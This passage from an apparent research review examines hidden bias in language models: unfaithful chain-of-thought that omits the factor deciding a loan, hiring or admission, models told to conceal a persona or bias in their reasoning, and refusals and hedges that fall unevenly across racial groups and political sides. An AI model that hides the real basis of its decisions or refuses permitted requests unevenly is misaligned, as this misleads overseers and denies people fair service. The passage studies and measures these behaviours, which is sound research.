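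Warning a model not to use race leaves the information about race in place, so Karvonen and Marks tried to remove that information from four open models. They averaged each model's internal numbers separately for Black and white people in a separate set of invented scenarios, and took the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They found a gender direction in the same way. Then, as the model processed a résumé, they moved its internal numbers to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.

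This edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni network, at either a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race caused the gaps. But the edit also changed other behavior. One model's overall acceptance rate in the realistic task rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points.

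The alumni networks also allow a rough check on whether subtler clues lead to more bias. They produced gaps of at most 7.6 points, compared with up to 11 for names and pronouns with the same company details, so making the group less visible did not increase the bias in this task.

One part of the experiment varied something like an excuse for rejecting candidates. Some prompts said that the job would attract more than 200 applications and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. This rule is an equally good reason to reject either of two people with the same résumé, so adding it makes a matched-justification design. When the three commercial models had to write a short justification before deciding, they showed no measurable racial gap with the company details alone. The gap returned when the top-10% rule was added, although none of the written justifications mentioned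 race.

Of all these results, this one looks most like the human pattern, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the rule makes interviews rarer, so the gap needs checking in log-odds. Second, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the rule and the researchers replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so for one of the three models the comparison is between different systems. Third, when the models answered only "yes" or "no", the company details produced a gap without the rule. A description of Meta's culture gives little excuse for preferring one of two identical résumés, so something other than the availability of an excuse must explain at least some of the bias.

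## Do models leave the deciding factor out of their reasoning?

Models often leave out a factor that changed their answer, at least when researchers planted it as a hint. In more realistic decisions about jobs, loans and university places, researchers have found that models also leave out factors such as gender and race, but these factors shifted decisions by only a few percentage points.

### Planted hints

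Turpin and colleagues first demonstrated in 2023 that models can leave the deciding factor out of their reasoning. They added misleading features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

Developers have since built *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that these models acknowledged the influence of a planted hint in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for non-reasoning models. The rate varies widely by model and hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into exam questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer. Young used the same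 kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

How often models omit the deciding factor also depends on how they receive it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 newer open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, including political ones. They checked whether answers that followed the preference came with any written decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models wrote down such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from something like an email chain than when a summary stated it. This resembles the finding that some models treat implied groups differently from named ones, but it concerns telling users what they want to hear, not bias against anyone.

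A model can easily mention a planted hint because it stands out from the rest of the question, but it may never explain the role of an applicant's gender, which is an ordinary part of an application.

### Searching for factors that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that models leave out of their reasoning in ordinary decisions. They call any attribute that might matter a *concept*. A concept counts as an unverbalized bias if changing it flips the model's decision significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changes. Repeating an applicant's religion in a list of facts, for example, doesn't count as citing it.

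The first condition concerns the imbalance between flips because the number of flips can be misleading. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with and without written reasoning on 41,404 counterfactual pairs about income, reoffending and credit. Reasoning made 3,508 pairs newly discordant and resolved only 620. Yet the gap between groups changed by at most 3.5 percentage points in any test, and not in a consistent direction, so many of the new flips probably cancelled out. Flips that cancel out are not a systematic shift, though someone who loses a loan because of their sex may still have a complaint.

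The search has six steps:

1. The researchers sort a task's inputs into 10 groups of similar cases and show three from each group to OpenAI's o3 model. It proposes concepts that might sway a biased evaluator, without seeing any decisions by the model under test.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite.
3. A third model rates whether the two versions differ in anything else that matters. The researchers drop the concept unless at least 75% of the sampled pairs get a good rating.
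4. The model under test decides on the original applications. If it cites a concept in more than 30% of its responses, the researchers drop that concept.
5. The model decides on the edited pairs, starting with about 200 and adding more in stages. At each stage, the researchers drop any concept that it cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
6. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the flips are lopsided.

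### McNemar's test

McNemar's test puts the earlier coin-toss reasoning about the 28 discordant satire requests into a formula. If *b* pairs flip one way and *c* flip the other, the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

The statistic will usually be small if the concept makes no difference.

Suppose a model reviews 200 loan applications, each in two versions, one describing the applicant as Buddhist and the other as Methodist. It approves both versions of 120 applications and rejects both versions of 60. It approves only the Buddhist version of 16 and only the Methodist version of 4. The approval rate is therefore 6 percentage points higher for the Buddhist versions, since (16 − 4) / 200 = 0.06. McNemar's statistic is 12² / 20 = 7.2, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 about 1.2% of the time.

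The same advantage is weaker evidence when more decisions flip. A less stable model might approve only the Buddhist version of 46 applications and only the Methodist version of 34. The advantage is still 6 points, but the statistic falls to 12² / 80 = 1.8, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time.

A result with a 1.2% probability is weak evidence if the researchers tested 50 concepts. With the usual 5% threshold and 50 independent concepts that have no effect, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look significant. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts. For 50 concepts, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%, and the split of 16 to 4 is no longer significant. If another 200 applications doubled the counts to 32 and 8, the probability would be about 0.02%, which is significant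 even after the correction.

Checking the results after every stage makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. The researchers therefore allowed early stopping only when the evidence was extremely strong. For example, if the final threshold is 0.1%, the p-value must be below about 3 in a million to stop halfway through. They also stopped testing concepts that had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. This saved about a third of the cost.

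These precautions make false alarms rare, but they also make the search miss real effects. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search five times on one model's loan decisions, it found a gender bias every time but a bias about minority ethnicity only twice.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The hiring task used 1,336 résumés for an IT job at Meta, and the other tasks used 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The search found 52 unverbalized biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points.

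| Task | Favoured applicants | Models with the bias, out of 7 | Advantage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People who wrote better English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
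| Loans | People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The hiring biases favoured women and Black candidates, as Karvonen and Marks had found with the same résumés. Every gender bias in the study favoured women, and every bias about race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. Women came out ahead whether the concept was "favors female" or "favors male", so the result didn't depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. Some of the 52 results are for the same bias in the same model, tested by changing a name in one case and a pronoun in another, so there are fewer than 52 separate discoveries.

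Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias against these groups, but they have no direct evidence. The hiring task covered only one job, so the models might not favour women for a job such as nursing. Reasoning that omits the deciding factor is incomplete whichever group the bias favours. The Princeton students who favoured Black applicants and cited grades also left race out of their explanations.

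### One debt ratio, two verdicts

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. It didn't cite religion in either response. Across all applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped.

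Another pair was about a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, Claude found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it listed him as African American, Claude described the income as strong and approved the loan.

A single pair like this proves little, because the researchers ran each version only once and Claude might have decided differently about the janitor on a second run. The evidence comes from the totals across 1,490 pairs, where Claude favoured minority applicants by 6.0 points. The published probability implies that about 150 pairs flipped, roughly 120 in favour of minority applicants and 30 against. If random flips go both ways equally often, about 30 of the 120 were random too, and ethnicity explains the other 90. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped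 pairs, or two or three pairs.

The explanations in these cases resemble the shifting criteria in the human experiments. But Arcuschin and colleagues didn't vary how easy it was to justify a rejection, so their results don't show that the bias appears only when an excuse is available. A small, constant bias would also mostly change decisions in borderline cases, where there are respectable reasons on both sides.

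### Checking the search against known biases

Researchers can test a detector on biases they create themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants, and either to hide this from its reasoning or to be open about it. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But the secret instructions were always to approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, which should produce a much larger effect than 3 or 4 points. The test is therefore little help in estimating how many small biases the search misses.

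Their experiment with political roles shows that a model can leave a factor out of its reasoning on request. When they told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as a radical Republican, it agreed with statements from a political questionnaire 32 percentage points more often than usual and mentioned the role in 48% of its reasoning. When they also told it to hide the role, the shift was 39 points and the reasoning never mentioned it. This concealment was deliberate, but the model was following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that models conceal things without being asked.

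Models trained to be biased don't always hide the bias in their reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), models with a trained-in racial bias openly used race in 79% of the reasoning that led to a biased answer. The rate was 44% for a gender bias and only 9% for an age bias. Whether a model leaves the deciding factor out of its reasoning can therefore depend on the particular bias, even when researchers instill all the biases in a similar way.

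### Does training a model to reason help?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether reasoning training makes explanations more complete by comparing two models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Developers trained QwQ-32B to reason by rewarding it for answers they could check, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conventionally, on examples of good responses.

On the loan task, the search found three unverbalized biases in each model. Both models favoured minority applicants. QwQ also favoured women, and the conventional model favoured people who wrote formally. The researchers excluded 97.0% of the concepts that significantly affected QwQ's decisions, and 97.2% of those that significantly affected the conventional model's, because the reasoning cited them.

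This looks very different from the 59% and 7% that Chua and Evans found with planted cues. Reasoning training may help a model notice and report an odd hint without making it more likely to report ordinary influences. But a comparison of two models on one task, with three biases each, could easily miss a moderate difference. The percentages also count whole concepts, so they don't show how often each model cited a concept when it mattered.

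### Biased thoughts and biased answers

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) had five small open models answer questions about stereotypes from BBQ and explain their thinking. A larger model judged whether each explanation was biased. The researchers then measured the correlation between biased explanations and biased answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

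The correlation between bias in a model's reasoning and bias in its answers was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias, and Rajwal and colleagues concluded that biased answers don't necessarily come with biased thoughts. The correlation was still moderate for age, nationality and social class, ranging from about 0.30 to 0.56.

Labelling errors could account for much of the mismatch. Suppose 20% of answers are biased and biased thoughts accompany exactly those answers. If 10% of the thought labels and 10% of the answer labels are wrong at random, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.53. Rajwal and colleagues also counted every wrong answer as biased, even "unknown" when the text contained the answer. *BiasTrace* (2026) is stricter, counting only wrong answers that follow the stereotype.

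Even with perfect labels, the correlation would combine two kinds of mismatch. A model can write a stereotyped thought and then give a fair answer, or it can write a neutral explanation for a stereotyped answer, and only the second is a bias hidden behind a neutral reason.

### Edits that change too much

The search by Arcuschin and colleagues assumes that the two versions of an application differ only in the concept being tested. They often differed in other ways too, so the researchers dropped 235 of the 556 proposed concepts (42%). For example, when the editing model made a candidate's school more prestigious, it sometimes also changed a two-year degree to a four-year one.

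Some flawed edits passed the check. In a loan application meant to test formal writing, the applicant in the casual version wanted money to "just relax and have some great times". The formal version described a holiday that would let the applicant's family recharge. A lender might prefer the formal version because it mentions a family or sounds less frivolous. The Spanish edits have a similar problem because they sometimes added experience in translation or bilingual teaching.

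A concept could pass with up to a quarter of its sampled pairs rated as flawed. If the flaws raised the approval rate in those pairs by 12 points, they would produce a 3-point effect overall, about the size of a typical result in the study. This is less of a worry for gender and race, because most of those edits changed little more than names and pronouns.

Arcuschin and colleagues investigated the Spanish result by comparing four languages in four models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. They take this as a sign that the models were responding partly to ethnicity. However, none of the results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ, the model with the original bias.

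### Does the 30% threshold matter?

Moving the 30% threshold to 20% or 40% would reclassify only about 5% or 6% of concepts at the first check for citations, because models tend to cite a concept either very often or hardly ever. A bigger problem is that the threshold applies to all discordant pairs, including those that flipped at random.

Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women in university admissions by 4.3 points over 1,290 pairs. The published probability implies that about 205 pairs flipped, 130 in favour of women and 75 in favour of men. Random flips could account for the 75 and a similar number of the 130, which leaves 55 that gender explains. If Gemini had cited gender in all 55 and in no others, it would have cited gender in 27% of the flipped pairs. The search would have classified this as an unverbalized bias, even though the model had cited gender in every pair where gender changed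 the decision.

Gemini cited gender in 10.9% of the discordant pairs, or about 22. Even if all of those were among the 55, it left gender out of the other 33. The finding therefore holds, but a result closer to 30% might not. Researchers could get a better estimate by running each version twice and measuring how often the decision changes.

### Mistakes by the judging model

Another model, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the reasoning cited a concept. On 100 test cases, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 84% of the time. Most of its errors were marking a citation where the annotators found none, which would usually make the search miss a bias rather than report a false one. Errors of this kind caused all six of the search's misses among the secret biases in Gemma. Both annotators were among the paper's authors, so people with a different idea of what counts as a citation might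 disagree with GPT-5-mini more often.

The choice of judge can change results considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion to Young's study, applied three judging methods to the same responses to planted hints. The share of responses classed as acknowledging the hint was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the method. Differences of this size between two studies may therefore come from the judges rather than the models.

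### Confidence intervals that include zero

For 17 of the 52 biases, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero, which would normally mean that chance could explain the result, yet all 52 passed a test with a threshold far stricter than 5%. This is probably because the intervals come from a method for comparing two separate groups of people. Here, each applicant appears in both groups, which removes most of the variation between applicants and makes the comparison more precise.

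Claude's 6.0-point preference for ethnic minorities has a published interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points. Taking the pairing into account narrows it to roughly 4.4 to 7.6, so the wide published intervals are a poor reason to dismiss the smaller biases.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict tests exclude borderline cases. That makes sense for the number of biases, but the measured size of each detected bias is more likely to be an overestimate. A small effect has a better chance of passing a strict test when random variation makes it look bigger.

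A concept that passes the test also doesn't necessarily matter more than one that fails. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, four concepts that had counted as unverbalized biases in other models shifted hiring decisions by 1.6 points on average, while five that had not reached significance shifted them by 2.0.

### Factors that the models did cite

Models disclosed most of the factors with the largest effects. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points in one test, and the model cited location in every pair where the decision flipped. Good English raised it by 21.5 points in another, and the model cited language in 79% of its reasoning. But good English was an unverbalized bias in loan decisions, so whether a model discloses a factor can depend on the task.

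Dropping these concepts makes sense in a search for hidden influences, but it doesn't show that the models explained every decision properly, because a model that cites a concept in 40% of flipped pairs still leaves it out of its reasoning in the other 60%.

Grok 4.1 Fast shows the difficulty best. It had no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because it wrote openly about applicants' backgrounds. For instance, it guessed from the name Shanice that an applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority and would add diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background but called it irrelevant, and the search counts that as citing the background. If the background changed the decision anyway, the reasoning would be false as well as incomplete, and the search would have discarded one of the clearest examples of a misleading explanation.

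### Newer models

All seven models in the study date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol by having them score CVs with and without demographic cues. The cues had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. Changing the cues altered the shortlists no more than running the same CVs again did.

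Arcuschin and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models are unbiased, because ordinary variation between runs can hide a small effect. They calculate that if 20% of pairs flip, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point bias requires about 1,600 pairs, even at the usual 5% significance threshold.

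## Do refusals and hedges fall unevenly across groups and political sides?

Many models refuse and hedge unevenly across groups and political sides, but the size and direction of the gap vary by model, and some models show no gap. Models usually give neutral reasons for refusing, such as preventing harm or staying impartial. Researchers have therefore found uneven refusals behind neutral wording, but they haven't shown that the neutral reasons enable the bias.

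One objection to these findings is that two requests can differ in real risk. An insult to one group may do more damage than an insult to another, which could justify refusing only the first. Experiments answer this objection best when they keep the task identical and change only who asks or who supplies the evidence.

### The reasons models give

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's policy and 1% cited a lack of ability.

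Models differ widely in the reasons they give for refusing, if they give any. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, usually gave no reason at all (92%, 77% and 68% of their refusals, respectively).

An ethical reason could easily hide a bias, because "this could cause harm" fits nearly any request that a model might refuse. When a model gives no reason, testers can't compare its reasons across matching cases and can only count refusals. But the requests in this study were harmful, and the researchers didn't vary whom they were about, so the 92% figure is not evidence of bias. Bias could more easily affect refusals in less clear-cut cases, such as requests for specialised advice, of which models refused only 47%, compared with 95% of requests about violent crime.

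### Insults about different groups

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B on 32,800 prompts, made by inserting each of 41 target groups into 800 harmful requests. One request was for a blog post arguing that the group didn't deserve good education or healthcare.

The models refused most often when the target was a marginalised group. Among nationalities, refusal rates were among the highest for Mexicans in every model and lowest for Americans, Canadians and the French. Models refused more requests about Jews and Muslims than about other religious groups. They also usually refused more requests about transgender people than about men or women, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. When a request combined two identities, such as a nationality and a gender, one often-refused identity was usually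 enough to keep the refusal rate high.

This bias protects marginalised groups, at least from insults written by these models. It may also be justified, since a text attacking a persecuted group may be more dangerous than the same text about the French. The experiment can't rule this out, because changing the target may also change how harmful the text is.

Real risk doesn't explain the whole pattern very well, though. Among religious groups, every model refused requests about Taoists least often, and it is hard to see why abuse of Taoists would be less harmful than abuse of Christians. The models may have seen few examples of anti-Taoist abuse in training. All the requests were also malicious, so greater danger to one group doesn't justify granting requests that target the others.

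### How developers score political balance

Political requests raise the same problem. Anthropic tests its models on 1,350 pairs of prompts about 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposing sides, such as persuasive essays for Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another model grades the responses in three ways:

- *Even-handedness* compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
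- *Opposing perspectives* measures how often a response includes caveats or counterarguments.
- *Refusals* measures how often the model declines to help.

In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* later reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

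These scores measure how often a pair is uneven, but not whether the uneven pairs favour one side or cancel out. The refusal rates have the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests, which could mean 5% on each side, or 10% on one side and none on the other.

The caveat scores are also overall rates, so they don't show whether a model qualifies one side's arguments far more often than the other's. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The even-handedness grade should catch some of any such imbalance, but how much depends on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude put more weight than GPT-5 did on whether the two responses had comparable substance and presentation. The two graders still agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test.

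OpenAI instead wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and one emotionally charged in each direction. GPT-5 grades each response from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for refusals without a valid justification, coverage that favours one side, political opinions that the model presents as its own, language that dismisses the user's view, and language that inflames it. A response's caveats and depth therefore count as bias only if it leaves out or underplays a legitimate view.

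The worst bias scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Unjustified refusals were rare. Strongly charged liberal questions shifted the models' answers more than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this estimate is a poor measure of bias in political conversations.

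Neither test fully controls for differences between the requests. For example, OpenAI pairs a mildly liberal question about why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border with a conservative one about the biggest costs of an open border, and the two need different answers. Anthropic's pairs match more closely, but if the evidence for one side's essay is weaker, an extra caveat there may simply be accurate.

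### The same request from different people

Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the request the same and changing only who makes it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put a short biography of the user before questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. The 2,700 biographies varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. The model had to answer on a five-point scale, so every user was asking for the same thing.

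Most of the open-weight models refused less than 1% of the time. Among the models that refused more often, three showed a clear difference by ideology on the first attempt:

| Model | Conservative user | Liberal user | Neutral user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |

Comparison with neutral users helps show where each gap comes from. Llama 3.1 8B treated neutral and conservative users about the same, so its gap is mostly leniency towards liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, which suggests that any stated ideology made it more cautious, and a conservative one much more so than a liberal one. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time and showed no difference of more than 5 percentage points on any attribute.

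Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often hedged instead of openly refusing, writing an overview of the issue without choosing a number. After repeated attempts, it still gave no usable answer to 47% of the prompts from conservative users, compared with 37% of those from liberal users. A test that counted only open refusals would have missed most of these cases.

Unequal risk is a poor explanation for these gaps, because a rating of an abortion policy is no more dangerous to give to a conservative than to a liberal. But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models shift their answers towards the user's stated ideology, so a model might refuse conservatives more often because its training made it more reluctant to express conservative views. That would still be a bias, but against conservative views more than against conservative users.

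Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, instead told 16 open-weight models to answer as a particular kind of person. The tasks were harmless, such as rating a text's politeness or its offensiveness. Averaged over those two tasks, the models refused 14.7% of the time when answering as a Black person, 12.3% as a white person, 8.4% as a transgender woman and 4.3% as a man.

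The high figure for white people suggests that many of these refusals were a reaction to any mention of race, although the models refused slightly more often for Black people. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between personas. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B never did. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, while Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors.

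### Refusals that bias tests discard

These studies treat a refusal as a result, but many bias tests remove refusals before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what those tests miss. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Some prompts asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person. Others asked what should be done, for instance about the person's request for housing assistance.

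Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any prompts. When the question was about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the question was about actions, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. A test that discarded refusals would have missed these differences.

Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and tried seven standard ways of scoring bias, including lists of biased or hurtful words and models acting as judges, but none identified the gap. With one word list, the average bias score of responses about North Koreans was originally 2.16 times that of responses about Americans, and the ratio fell to 1.95 when refusals were included. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so including refusals made the group that the model refused more often look better treated.

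Another word list did seem to detect the gap, but only because it contained "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". The original search pattern for refusals also missed twenty responses about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". This error reduced the measured ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15 on the prompts about actions.

The model judges failed because they received only one response at a time. The Llama judge sometimes flagged a refusal as unequal service, but it couldn't determine which group the tested model refused more often.

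Unlike refusals, hedges were more common for Americans. About 18% of answers to prompts about Americans began with a disclaimer that the model was an AI, compared with 6% for North Koreans, so counting disclaimers as refusals would have hidden part of the gap. A serious objection to treating the gap as bias is that the risks differ. Helping a North Korean find housing could raise questions about sanctions that don't arise with an American, and Kashif and colleagues accept that this may explain some refusals.

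### The same evidence from different people

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, remove this difference with a game in which the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's identity. One urn holds mostly red chips, and another holds mostly blue chips in the same proportion. The model sees a chip from one of the urns and estimates the probability that it came from the mostly red urn. Then another participant, the reporter, draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model isn't given this figure. It has to estimate the reporter's reliability, explain that estimate and update its probability for the urn.

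Suppose the red urn is 70% red and the two urns are equally likely before the report. A reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time reports red from the red urn with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and from the blue urn with probability 0.38. A report of red should therefore raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 62%. If the model set the reporter's reliability at 1, that probability would rise to 70%. At a reliability of 0.5, a red report is equally likely from either urn, so the probability stays at 50%.

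Arnold and colleagues treat an estimate of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter. Declining looks like a separate decision rather than extreme distrust. If the estimates ranged gradually from trust to distrust, many would fall just above 0.5, but in every model at most 1.4% fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

The researchers described the reporter in 22 ways, including "a Black participant", "a white elementary school girl" and "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran each description 30 times on each of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, testing four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,600 sessions in all. GPT-5.6 Luna had the widest racial gap. At high effort, it declined to assess Black reporters in 69 of 150 sessions (46%) and white reporters in 13 of 150 (9%), a difference far too large to be due to chance.

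When Luna did assess a Black reporter, it gave an average reliability of 0.85, slightly more than the 0.81 for white reporters. A test that left out the declined cases would have concluded that Luna favoured Black reporters. To measure what such a test misses, let π be the share of sessions in which the model declines and *d* its average trust when it doesn't. Then:

overall trust = (1 − π) × *d* + π × 0.5 = *d* − π × (*d* − 0.5)

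The last term, π × (*d* − 0.5), is the hidden deficit, or the trust a reporter loses because the model sometimes declines. It was about 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.16 for Black reporters and 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.03 for white reporters. Overall trust was therefore 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white reporters, compared with a true reliability of 0.8.

The two effects can also cancel out. Luna declined to assess the Black male professor 27% of the time and the white male professor 10% of the time, but average trust was 0.77 for both, so comparing only the averages would have shown no difference between them.

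Other models behaved quite differently:

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black reporter | Declined, white reporter | Overall trust, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | +0.013 |
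| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | +0.050 |

Terra declined to assess white reporters more often than Black ones. Opus 5 never declined, but it assessed Black reporters as slightly more trustworthy. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing from the table because a safety filter often blocked the request before the model answered. The filter blocked 66% of requests with a Black reporter and 41% of those with a white one. Only Luna and Fable's filter showed a large gap against Black reporters.

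Unequal risk can't explain Luna's gap, because the urns, chips and reports didn't depend on the description. Luna's responses usually cited a lack of information about the reporter's honesty, and sometimes added that it would not use race. In one session with a Black male professor, Luna chose 0.5 and wrote that it wouldn't adjust for race, gender or profession. But it had just as little information about the white reporters' honesty, and a model that ignored race would have declined equally often for both groups.

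The explanation may still be partly true. To avoid judging people by race, Luna may have learned to refuse to judge them at all when the prompt mentioned a race it treated as sensitive. Arnold and colleagues call the result *invisibilization*, a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its people.

The wording of the description also mattered. When Luna declined to assess a "Black" reporter, it mentioned identity 65% of the time. In Spanish, the models never mentioned identity when they declined to assess a reporter described as "negro", but they mentioned it in 70% of refusals for "afrodescendiente", which can refer to the same people. Luna declined to assess "Indigenous" reporters 67% of the time, its highest rate for any single word for race or nationality, but mentioned identity in only 3% of those refusals. Models also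 declined more often when given an irrelevant description, such as being left-handed, than when given none.

### What happens when the excuse changes?

Arnold and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that the reporter's claims "are not always accurate". This is close to a matched-justification design, because the warning gives the model an equally good reason to doubt Black and white reporters. At low effort, Luna declined more often with the warning, rising from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones, so the gap grew from 21 to 35 percentage points.

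Most of that growth disappears when the gap is measured in log-odds, which rose only from 1.24 to 1.48. If the bias had stayed constant on this scale, a rate of 37% for white reporters would have meant about 67% for Black reporters, and the observed rate was 72%. Chance could easily produce a difference that small with groups of about 150 sessions, as in the main experiment. The warning made Luna decline far more often overall, but there's little sign that it made Luna more biased.

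The political results show the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B refused questions about Gaza more than any other topic, presumably because caution is easiest to justify there. It refused 64.9% of them from conservative users and 50.1% from liberals, a gap of 0.61 in log-odds, compared with 0.68 across all topics. In Kashif and colleagues' results, by contrast, the gap grew from 1.6 in log-odds for questions about feelings to 3.2 for questions about actions. But the 3.2 depends on the only two North Korean prompts that Llama didn't refuse, and sanctions justify refusing questions about actions more than questions about feelings.

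Telling Luna to ignore the description didn't solve the problem. It then declined 63–93% of the time for every group, including reporters with no description. What did help was giving models a record of the reporter's honesty. In this version, the game lasted twelve rounds, and after each one the model learned whether the report had been true. The model also received a score each round:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

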